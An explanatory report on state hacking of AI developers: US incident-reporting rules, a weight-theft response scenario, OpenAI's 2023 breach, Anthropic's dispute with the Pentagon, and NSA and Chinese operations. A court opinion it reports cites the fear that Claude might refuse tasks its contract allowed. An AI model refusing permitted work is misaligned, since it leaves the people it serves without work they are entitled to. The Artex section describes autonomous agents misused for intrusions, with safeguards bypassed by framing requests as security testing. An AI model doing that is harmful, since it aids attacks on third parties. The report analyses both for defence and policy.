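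On 1 November 35 business associations asked Congress to extend the act for ten more years. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It would also require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. The Senate's version does not extend the act. Starks (2026) explains in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants limits on the agency CISA in exchange for an extension. He says the agency's past work threatened free speech, which the Biden administration denied. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a large bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. He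 was still negotiating the text, according to Richman (2026) in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. Government funding was also due to run out on 11 December, so another short extension would not be surprising.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. CISA published a draft of the incident-reporting rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Under the draft, organisations in 16 sectors would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

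Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the rule would probably cover a large AI developer. However, many companies have asked CISA to narrow it, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the final definition of who is covered is still unknown. A company that wants to report earlier can do so voluntarily and ask CISA to protect the information from disclosure under a separate program for critical infrastructure information.

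A company listed on an American stock exchange cannot always keep a cyberattack secret. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, requires it to describe an incident publicly within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. Privately held AI developers have no such duty unless they list their shares.

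The Attorney General can delay the filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Justice Department can grant up to 30 days, then up to 30 more, and in extraordinary cases a final 60, for a total of 120. Any further delay needs the SEC's approval. The department considers whether the announcement itself would be dangerous, so even a very serious theft may not qualify. Valid grounds include a software flaw that has no fix yet, sensitive government information on the affected system, and a planned police operation that publicity would spoil. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a note for corporate lawyers, reports a Justice Department official's remark that companies had used the delay several times in its first six months. According to LexBlog, trade associations want the SEC to drop the whole disclosure requirement because they say it forces companies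 to disclose incidents they don't yet fully understand and then face lawsuits over them.

### Where an AI company can call

The NSA announced an AI Security Center in September 2023 and placed it in its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the agency that works with private companies. The Collaboration Center mainly serves firms that do defence work, giving them threat information and some free protection, so an AI company with a Pentagon contract can presumably get help more easily than one without.

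In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for AI incidents, developed with AI companies and other agencies. It sets out what information a developer should send CISA after an attack on an AI system, and how CISA will analyse and share it. The playbook is voluntary and relies on the protections of the 2015 act, so it becomes less useful whenever Congress lets the act lapse.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI, led by DHS. Banks have had a similar centre since 1999. Members report attacks to the centre's staff, who remove the names and send the technical details to the other members. This may work less well in AI, where there are only a few leading developers. If a report mentions stolen weights and a cluster of several thousand chips, the other members can probably guess which company was attacked.

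The simplest way to report an attack is through the nearest FBI field office. For the QTFY attacks, the agencies asked victims for details that a security team can write down in ten minutes: the date, time and place of the incident, the kind of activity, the number of people affected, the type of equipment and a contact.

### An intruder is copying the weights

Suppose an AI developer has a one-terabyte model and limits data leaving the network that stores the weights to ten megabits per second. At nine on a Monday morning, its staff discover that a server has been sending data to a rented machine in Virginia at that limit for two days.

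By then the thief has about 216 gigabytes, a little over a fifth of the file, and needs another week for the rest. If the thief first shrank the model to half its size, the same 216 gigabytes is 43 per cent of it, and the rest will take about three days. A fifth of a model's weights is probably not much use, because the model needs all its layers to work. The company has to choose quickly among three courses of action.

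- If it cuts the connection, the thief gets nothing more by this route but knows that somebody has noticed.
- If it watches for a day to learn more, it loses another 108 gigabytes.
- If it quietly slows the connection to one megabit per second, it loses about 11 gigabytes a day, roughly one per cent of the model. The thief may put this down to a bad network, or may not.

Most companies would be wiser to cut the connection than to slow it. Slowing it is the best of the three options for investigators, but it relies on the company having found the only leak, and an intruder good enough to reach the weights may have a second route. The FBI may ask the company to wait, but the company decides.

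In the first hour, staff should stop discussing the incident on company email and chat, which the intruder may be reading. They should save the logs and the server's memory before restarting anything. They will also call their lawyers and probably an outside firm that investigates break-ins.

The company should tell the FBI the same morning, because the machine in Virginia is within the FBI's reach. Agents can send the hosting company a letter that obliges it to keep its records for 90 days, and meanwhile ask a judge for a warrant to search or seize the machine. The warrant would be useless if the machine were in Shanghai. If the thief has been storing the stolen data temporarily on the Virginia machine, agents might recover the only copy outside the company, though a careful thief would have been moving the data on as it arrived.

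The company should also ask the NSA for help by Monday afternoon, directly or through the FBI. The NSA can check whether its foreign intelligence includes anything on the machine's address or the intruder's tools, and it may reply with more addresses to look for. It may explain why those addresses matter only to an employee with a security clearance, and a young company may not have such an employee.

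| Who | What they can do in the first days | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Cut the connection, change passwords and keys, rebuild servers | Enter the thief's machine to delete the stolen files |
| FBI | Preserve records, seize American servers with a warrant, ask foreign police for help | Reach a server in China |
| NSA | Search its foreign intelligence and pass on what it can release | Arrest anyone or freely monitor machines in the United States |
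| CISA | Give technical help if asked and warn other companies | Recover the files or order the hosting company to do anything |

The company can wait until Tuesday to contact CISA, when it will have a list of hostile network addresses that CISA can use to warn other AI developers. They may have the same intruder and would want to know before it finishes copying their data.

An attacked company may also have to meet reporting deadlines. A cleared defence contractor has to report to the Department of War within 72 hours of discovering the attack. Once the critical-infrastructure rule is in force, a covered company will have about the same time to report to CISA. A listed company has to tell the public within four business days of deciding that the theft is material. If it wants a delay, it should explain why to the FBI long before that deadline, even before it has finished deciding whether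 the theft is material. Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) warns that the four days keep running while the request is pending, so the company has to file if no answer comes in time.

The Attorney General might well agree to a delay in this case if the intruder used a flaw that nobody can fix yet or if the FBI is about to seize the server. Fear of embarrassment or a falling share price wouldn't justify one. The delay can also apply to only some details, so the company announces the break-in on time but withholds what the hackers were after.

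If the whole model file has reached a computer in China, no agency can get it back. The government could still charge or sanction people, restrict trade with companies that use the model, and prepare for what a hostile service might do with it. Nearly everything that would help the developer itself has to happen in the first week, when it knows least about who the intruder is.

### Do the hackers come back?

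Usually they do, as far as the public record shows.

| Who | What the American government did | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Behzad Mesri, Iranian hacker | Charged him in 2017 over the theft from HBO | He led a hacking group for the MOIS from 2023 at the latest, according to the Treasury |
| APT41, Chinese group | Charged five alleged members in September 2020 | The group broke into at least six American state governments between May 2021 and February 2022, according to Mandiant |
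| i-Soon, contractor to the MSS | Charged eight employees in March 2025 | MSS Unit 9086, once an i-Soon customer, had ties to QTFY's company in June 2026 |
| Handala, for the MOIS | Seized its websites in March 2026 | It published the FBI director's emails eight days later |

Of the cases in the table, i-Soon gives the least reason to hope that exposing a contractor will stop the spying. The charges may have hurt i-Soon badly, but its customer could hire another firm.

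Four cases are too few to show how often groups return, and they are a biased selection because a group that gives up after an indictment makes no news. A group that changes its tools and name may seem to have given up, while a security firm gives it a new label. Some apparent returns may be different people using the same old code. A fair test would need a list of every group that a government had named, compiled before anyone knew what happened next, and several years of data from more than one security firm.

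Arrests and clean-ups have clearer results. Xu Zewei can't hack while he is in an American jail, and the web shells that the FBI deleted in 2021 stopped working. Ordinary precautions seem to help at least as much. Eight of the 23 entries in the FBI's sample of QTFY's activity are scans followed by a failed attempt to break in, and the agencies describe only one set of the group's exploits, from September 2024, as zero-days. Installing updates would have protected a company against many of the group's other exploits.

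Whether a hacking group returns matters most to organisations that are attacked repeatedly, such as hospitals and ministries. A thief needs to succeed only once to get a model's weights, so an AI company has more reason to care how fast the agencies respond on the first day. There is almost no public evidence about how fast they do. If the NSA has ever warned an AI company in time to stop a theft, both sides had good reason to keep quiet, and since the EPIC ruling a request for the NSA's records would almost certainly fail.

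## Why do companies sometimes keep domestic agencies at a distance?

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, and the company did not tell the FBI or the public. The public learned of it in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The Times relied on two anonymous people who knew about the incident, and OpenAI has since confirmed part of their account.

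### OpenAI's 2023 breach

The hacker copied design details of OpenAI's latest technologies from an online forum where employees discussed them, but didn't get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. OpenAI said it had also told its board and fixed the underlying flaw, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024).

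The executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They didn't call the FBI because they saw no threat to national security, believing the hacker was a private person with "no known ties" to a foreign government. Published accounts don't explain why they believed this. They may have had good evidence, such as a boast from someone they could identify, and nobody has publicly shown that they were wrong.

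Still, a hacker with "no known ties" to a foreign government could have ties that OpenAI didn't know about. Finding out who is behind an intruder's address usually takes the FBI's warrants or the NSA's intelligence. The executives decided that they didn't need the government because they believed the hacker had no such ties, but they probably couldn't confirm that without the government's help.

A private hacker could also have offered the forum's contents to an MSS bureau months later, as American prosecutors say i-Soon's staff did with stolen mailboxes, and OpenAI's logs would have looked the same either way. The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual might have been a reason not to contact the NSA, but breaking into a company's computers is a crime whoever does it, and the FBI routinely investigates private individuals.

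In the executives' defence, the stolen details may have been out of date within months, and the industry worried less about theft at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times in June 2024 that someone else owning her company's latest technology probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society. By late 2026 Anthropic was calling the protection of the most powerful models a national security problem.

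In 2023, after the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a programme at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. If the hacker was a private individual, as the executives believed, Aschenbrenner's case was stronger, because a foreign intelligence service could presumably read the researchers' forum too.

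OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the stated reason was leaking other information, but the real one was political. A spokeswoman said the concerns he had raised at the company "did not lead to his separation". *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the alleged leak was to journalists. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the memo's argument doesn't depend on why he was fired.

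OpenAI has since put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board and its safety committee. He presumably knows whom to contact about a break-in, but the company still decides whether to report one.

### Why victims stay silent

The best figure on how many victims report attacks comes from a criminal case. In July 2022 FBI agents secretly got into the servers of Hive, a gang that locked companies' computers and demanded ransoms, and for about seven months they could see whom it was attacking. When the FBI shut Hive down in January 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray said that only about a fifth of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

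Estimates like this are rare because unreported incidents are normally impossible to count. The figure may not apply to espionage. Victims of espionage often don't know they have been attacked, which would lower the share reported. But they also can't quietly pay a spy service to end the attack, as a company can with a ransomware gang, and that could raise the share.

Companies have several reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. The news may drive away customers and investors. Customers may sue, and a dated report to the FBI would help their lawyers show what the company knew and when. A regulator may ask why the protection was so weak. Once the FBI opens a case, it decides whom to pursue and when, and prosecutors may want employees to testify.

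Disclosing an attack also invites awkward questions. When Anthropic published its account of the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude Code, it shared what it knew with the authorities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, praised its openness but asked how it had noticed the attack, how it had identified the group as Chinese, and which agencies and companies had been targeted, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation". OpenAI had avoided such a response in 2023 by not disclosing a breach.

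Advocates of reporting have decent answers to most of these worries. A company can tell the FBI without telling the public, and American indictments usually leave victims unnamed. The APT10 indictment, for example, refers to a helicopter manufacturer without naming it. In trade-secret trials, judges can order the parties to protect the secret. The 2015 information-sharing act shields some of what companies share, as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

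Anonymity protects a leading AI developer less well, because there are so few of them that a reader could guess which one it was. But silence may not last either. OpenAI kept its breach quiet for about fifteen months, and when the story came out, it involved a dismissed employee and raised the question of why nobody had called the FBI. Companies concerned about publicity should probably compare reporting a breach now with having it leak later, since they can't count on keeping it secret forever.

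### When the agency is the one listening

Technology companies have a more specific reason to be wary of the NSA. In 2010, Google reportedly asked the agency for help against Chinese hackers. In October 2013, the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from the private cables that linked Google's data centres and from those that linked Yahoo's. The newspaper relied on documents taken by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The agencies called the programme MUSCULAR.

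The tap exploited a gap in Google's encryption. Google encrypted the connection between a Gmail user's computer and its nearest servers. Those servers removed the encryption, and the data travelled between Google's data centres in readable form, because the company had treated its own cables as safe. Anyone with access to a cable could copy the data without breaking into a Google computer. The agencies did this outside the United States, where Executive Order 12333 sets looser rules than the surveillance law that applies inside the country.

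The NSA also had a more formal way to get data from both companies. A 2008 amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let it compel American providers to hand over the messages of particular foreigners abroad, under rules approved by a secret court. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand basic customer records without a judge's approval, and it usually forbids the company to tell anyone. AI companies hold records of what millions of people have asked a chatbot, so they have reason to expect both kinds of order.

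The NSA answered that it was pursuing legitimate foreign targets and wasn't using the looser rules to get around the law. Keith Alexander, its director, denied that the agency had access to Google's or Yahoo's servers. His denial could have been true, since the reported tap was on the cables between the servers.

The companies responded mainly with engineering. Google sped up a project to encrypt traffic between its data centres, and Yahoo announced one of its own. In December 2013 Brad Smith, Microsoft's top lawyer, wrote that government snooping potentially constituted an "advanced persistent threat", the term that security firms shorten to APT when they number Chinese hacking groups. Several companies also asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many secret orders they received. A settlement in January 2014 let them report the numbers in broad ranges. Twitter thought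 the ranges were too vague to be useful, sued, and eventually lost.

These concerns aren't necessarily a reason not to call the NSA about an intruder. The agency's collection abroad and the secret orders don't depend on whether a company has called it. A company that stays away after a break-in is just as exposed to any successors to MUSCULAR, and has one fewer source of help against the MSS. Google protected its users against both agencies by encrypting the cables.

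A company that calls the NSA for help tells it more about itself, such as which flaw the intruder used. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw nobody else knows about is useful for both jobs. The government has a process for deciding when to keep such flaws secret and when to tell the manufacturer, but outsiders see little of it. An AI company whose model has found a mathematical shortcut through widely used encryption would face a more serious version of this problem, because reading foreign messages is central to the NSA's work. In December 2026 the agency warned the public about discoveries of this kind, which is some evidence that its defensive side has influence, though it could still use a shortcut itself.

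### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic was in court against the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The department began using Claude for military operations in 2024, according to an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

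On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger the government's systems. They ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the official justification as "slim".

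There are two cases because the department used two laws. Anthropic (2026) said in a brief that it was challenging each designation in a different court. The courts have disagreed so far.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | A general procurement law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Early order | Judge blocked the designation temporarily on 26 March | Appeals court refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
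| Main ruling | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | Appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September |
| Afterwards | Government had already appealed against the March order | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The Washington ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided in late November, so the designation still stood. Morse (2026), in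 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the panels it left alone.

The judges in Washington didn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The company's good intentions made no difference, because the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Thayer (2026) argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the designation. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but not that a supplier the military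 depends on may keep control over lawful uses of its product.

Seventeen former security officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, sided with Anthropic. They argued that the decision came before the reasons, since Hegseth issued his formal determination four days after the public announcement. Anthropic says it received one of the documents, dated 3 March, only on 19 March. The former officials warned that the ruling would let any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor". Anthropic made a similar argument in its own request about companies that refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

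The majority's worry that Claude might refuse an order halfway through an operation makes sense as a reason for an army not to buy it. It is a much weaker explanation for the ban announced in February on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which looks more like a punishment than a precaution. The California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions.

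The dispute makes it more awkward for Anthropic to ask federal agencies for ordinary help. On 8 September the NSA, with the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of copying Claude and other American models. Seventeen days later the NSA's parent department won a ruling that treats Claude as a danger. There seems to be no public report of any agency refusing to help Anthropic with an intruder. But the company's lawyers might well hesitate to describe a serious break-in to a department that has argued in court that Anthropic is a risk. The department based that designation on the limits built into Claude, not on weak security, but a record of weak security could support another designation.

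Anthropic was able to take its own government to court and win at least one of the cases. According to the former officials, the department is also still interested in Claude Mythos, so it has its own reason to want the model kept out of the MSS's hands.

### Hackers in the agencies' own networks

A company may also doubt whether the agencies can protect what it tells them. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China, using an AI tool called Artex, were "most likely responsible" for several break-ins at American agencies. Freedom Bunker's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected In Cyber Mayhem Of CIA, FBI Systems* (2026), a repost of a commentary on the report, lists the Agriculture Department among the victims. It also names two of the systems involved, an unclassified platform that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse intelligence, and the FBI's National Crime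 Information Center.

In July 2026, a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free program for testing an organisation's defences. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. Artex has no model of its own, so it sends requests to an outside one, such as Claude or GPT. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) notes that hackers mostly choose cheap DeepSeek models, which show no obvious safeguards when a request is presented as security testing. In some intrusions, hackers have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The engineer took the program down in October, but copies are still circulating.

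Finding Artex on a network is weak evidence of who is using it. In its notice dated 13 November, the FBI blames "a variety of malicious cyber actors" and mentions thieves who stole about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) doesn't name a state either. Microsoft provided better evidence in November, when it said that prominent Chinese state-backed groups were using Artex, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Microsoft's statement doesn't tie a particular group to the FBI's network, though. The officials who made that link spoke anonymously, and Hindustan Times reports that it wasn't clear how significant the breaches were or whether they went beyond opportunistic probing.

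The risk to a company depends on which system the hackers entered. Police use the National Crime Information Center to look up wanted people and stolen property, so a report about an AI company's weak points wouldn't normally be there. The intelligence platform is a bigger worry because it was unclassified, as company reports usually are. It isn't publicly known whether the platform contained such reports.

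Greig lists recent breach disclosures by the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the federal courts, the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. He doesn't say which involved Artex, and CISA wouldn't tell him how many agencies were affected. A technology company would probably share secrets with several of these bodies, so their breaches are a good reason to tell them only what they need.

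President Trump responded to the breaches by saying, "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us." But an agency with a hacked database can still do its job. The FBI can seize a server in Virginia while an intruder is reading its crime records, and the NSA's interception abroad doesn't use the FBI's network. Private firms that investigate break-ins are stretched as well. They told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more break-ins over the past month than a year earlier.

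The breaches damage the agencies' credibility when they advise companies on security. CISA says that tools like Artex increase the speed and scale of hacking but don't change the methods or the flaws hackers use. Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. The White House now gives federal agencies three days to repair the most dangerous ones, which is long enough for a three-hour attack to run 24 times.

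### CISA's missing staff

CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. About 600 of them took a buyout, and almost all of the senior officials left. The administration had wanted a smaller agency, and its proposed 2026 budget would have cut CISA from 3,732 posts to 2,649. Trump officials justified the cuts partly by accusing CISA of censorship in its work on misinformation.

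The White House changed course in late November 2026, saying that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected over 400 more in the coming months. Even if all of them arrive, CISA will have replaced only about 600 of the 1,000 people who left. Hiring also doesn't restore lost experience. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that those who left include David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. In August, House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to find out what the agency can no longer do, because little is publicly known about what it has lost.

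The hiring also clashes with the budget. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $385 million and about 867 posts from CISA, including some that work with outside partners. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run the agency, told senators on 19 November that he didn't necessarily believe more money meant more security. That is fair as a general point, but he also said he couldn't judge the agency's needs before taking office. CISA has had no confirmed director during Trump's second term, and CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* notes that LoSapio has little time to be confirmed before Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

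The cuts at CISA matter less to a rich AI developer with an intruder in its network, which can hire its own investigators, than to the other organisations CISA warns. In July, for example, it briefed several states about a threat to water systems. If CISA has fewer people to read companies' reports, one of the better public-spirited reasons for sending them, helping it warn others, becomes weaker.

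### Which objections fit which agency

A company that distrusts "the government" may be turning down help from an agency that its objection hardly touches.

| Objection | FBI | NSA | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in becomes public | Real if prosecutors bring charges | Slight, since the agency needn't even admit a conversation | Slight while the 2015 act lasts |
| The company loses control of the inquiry | Strongest here | Slight | Slight, since CISA advises and the company decides |
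| The agency wants data for itself | Real, through secret demands for records | Strongest here | Slight |
| The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic | Only through the president | Direct, since the NSA is part of the department | Only through the president |
| The agency can't guard secrets or lacks people | Real, after this autumn's breaches | Not on Greig's list, though its parent department is | Real, mainly for lack of people |

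On this view, OpenAI had a weak case for staying silent in 2023. It needed the FBI, and the strongest objections to involving the FBI are about publicity and control. Those are serious drawbacks, but the executives reportedly gave an unrelated reason, that the hacker did not work for a foreign state.

A company that reports an attack to one agency can't fully control which others learn of it. Under the 2015 act, technical details sent through CISA's automated system go on to other departments, including the Pentagon and the Justice Department. Privacy groups opposed the law partly for that reason. A company that would rather not deal with the NSA can therefore end up informing it anyway, though the NSA should receive only hostile addresses and malicious code. The act requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat, so an AI company has to strip customers'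 conversations from its logs before sending them.

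## Does the same pattern hold for companies in China?

The pattern broadly holds in China. The NSA has broken into at least one large Chinese technology company. When the MSS accused the NSA of a more recent attack, the MSS also described how it had helped the victim recover. The two countries differ more in what a company must do for its own government and what happens if it refuses.

### The NSA inside Huawei

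Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes phones and equipment for telephone and internet networks. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing documents taken by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers in an operation called Shotgiant. According to Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014), the NSA copied a list of 1,400 customers, training material for engineers and the source code of some products. Huawei sent all staff email through one office in Shenzhen, so the NSA could also read much of it from January 2009, including messages from the founder, Ren Zhengfei. In one internal document, the NSA complained of having "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

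*Latest Leak* (Memmott, 2014), citing the Times, reports that the NSA wanted to know whether Huawei worked with China's military. The agency also wanted to use Huawei's equipment to get into its customers' networks, and to attack them if the president ordered it. IEEE Spectrum lists Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba among the target countries. A Kenyan telephone company that bought Huawei routers therefore had reason to fear both the NSA, which wanted to enter its network, and the Chinese intelligence service that American officials suspected of using Huawei.

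Der Spiegel's documents didn't show whether the NSA had found evidence for that suspicion. Huawei's spokesman, Bill Plummer, argued that if the spying had happened, the Americans must know that the company was independent and should tell the public. His argument assumes that the NSA found no such evidence.

The evidence for Shotgiant is unusually good because it comes from the NSA's own files. The White House wouldn't discuss the operation and defended American spying in general. The NSA's own hacking unit carried out the operation, which puts it on the fifth rung of the ladder of state involvement, "carried out by officers". Der Spiegel reported that the FBI was also involved, so by its account two of the agencies that American companies call for help took part in breaking into a Chinese company.

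The NSA also targeted equipment made by American companies. A leaked NSA catalogue listed hidden programs for Huawei's routers and firewalls, as well as devices for servers made by Dell and Hewlett-Packard. According to IEEE Spectrum, NSA staff installed these devices by intercepting the servers on their way to the buyer.

### The accusation over China's clocks

On 19 October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, a state research institute that keeps China's standard time. It isn't a company, but banks, power grids, telephone networks and the military all depend on its signal. The ministry made the claim in a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that the post contained no evidence. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, did publish some, in a technical report released the same day. It describes the attack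 in four stages:

1. From March 2022 the intruders used a flaw in the text-message service of a foreign brand of phone to spy on more than ten employees.
2. In September 2022 they took the login for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. They used that computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023 to explore the network.
3. In August 2023 they installed a program that worked only if they switched off the antivirus software first. The following spring they brought in better ones, which sent data out through four layers of encryption.
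4. In May and June 2024 they attacked the centre's firewall and the server that checks users' logins, and stole data from the server.

CNCERT blames the NSA mainly because one of the intruders' programs closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, and they hid their tools in the same part of Windows as earlier NSA software. It also lists the addresses of servers used to control the attack. Western security firms publish the same kind of evidence, and outsiders can check some of it.

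They might also object that CNCERT could compare the code only because it had a copy of DanderSpritz, and that other people may have copies too. CNCERT also stresses that the intruders often logged in during the early hours in Beijing, which is the afternoon in Washington, but a thief from anywhere might prefer to work while the staff are asleep. The two thefts that CNCERT times to the hour began at nine in the morning, presumably Beijing time, which was nine in the evening in Washington. CNCERT dates one of them to 13 July, although it says the last stage ended in June. The "42 weapons" in the headlines include 25 modules for a single program.

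The ministry's most serious claim, that the NSA meant to "disable and sabotage" a ground-based timing system, has the least support. CNCERT sorts the main tools into three types, used for keeping a foothold, carrying hidden traffic and stealing data. None of these is for sabotage, though an attacker could later use a foothold for that purpose.

No Chinese ally or private security firm has backed the accusation, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny it, and gave the same answer when EPIC asked about Google. On the scale applied earlier to break-ins at technology companies, the link is "moderate" at best, because the only accuser has an interest in the claim and others can test only part of the evidence. Western commentators see such accusations as an attempt to distract from China's own hacking,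 but the accusations could be true even if that is why China publishes them.

The Record also notes that a time service with military uses is an ordinary target for spies, and that the United States openly treats espionage as part of statecraft. An earlier case involved a similar target. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported that in September 2022 a Chinese government centre accused the NSA of "tens of thousands" of attacks on Chinese targets, including Northwestern Polytechnical University, a public research institution that the American Justice Department considers a military university.

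Chinese state media described the MSS's help in terms that could also describe help from the FBI or CISA. MSS officers reportedly secured evidence, guided the centre's own investigation, cut off the attack and improved the defences. Neither the centre nor any independent source has said how well this worked.

### Who attacked DeepSeek?

On 27 January 2025, as its new chatbot was becoming famous, DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". It did not name the method or the attacker, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025). For a while, only people with mainland Chinese phone numbers could sign up.

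The Chinese security firm XLab dated the start of the attacks on DeepSeek to 3 or 4 January. It described them as distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service with so much traffic that real users can't get through. NSFOCUS, another Chinese security firm, recorded three waves between 25 and 27 January. Its *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* describes how the attackers followed DeepSeek's website when the company moved it to a new internet address. On 30 January XLab saw that attack commands had risen more than a hundredfold in two days, with at least two botnets (networks of hijacked computers) taking part, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

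Chinese state media reported that the attacks on DeepSeek came from American internet addresses. The BBC couldn't verify this in *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'*. Even if true, it would be weak evidence of who was responsible, because attackers can use hijacked computers. Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* lists the American addresses among thousands of others. Flooding a website also doesn't steal anything, so it would be an odd choice for an intelligence service that wanted DeepSeek's methods. A criminal or an amateur could have done it. The published evidence doesn't tie the attacks to any government, and DeepSeek didn't accuse one.

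### The minister's two American models

In September 2026, Chen Yixin published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator that listed six risks from AI. He wrote that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking because they speed up the search for software flaws and the writing of malware. He alleged no attack with either model, so his warning is a forecast, much like the American warnings that Iran's MOIS might go after AI laboratories.

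Martin reports that he began with a political danger, "hostile forces" using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. In an earlier article for the same journal, he had called online rumours the most prevalent danger, according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. An American security official would be unlikely to put rumours first, but the MSS is responsible for political security as well as spying.

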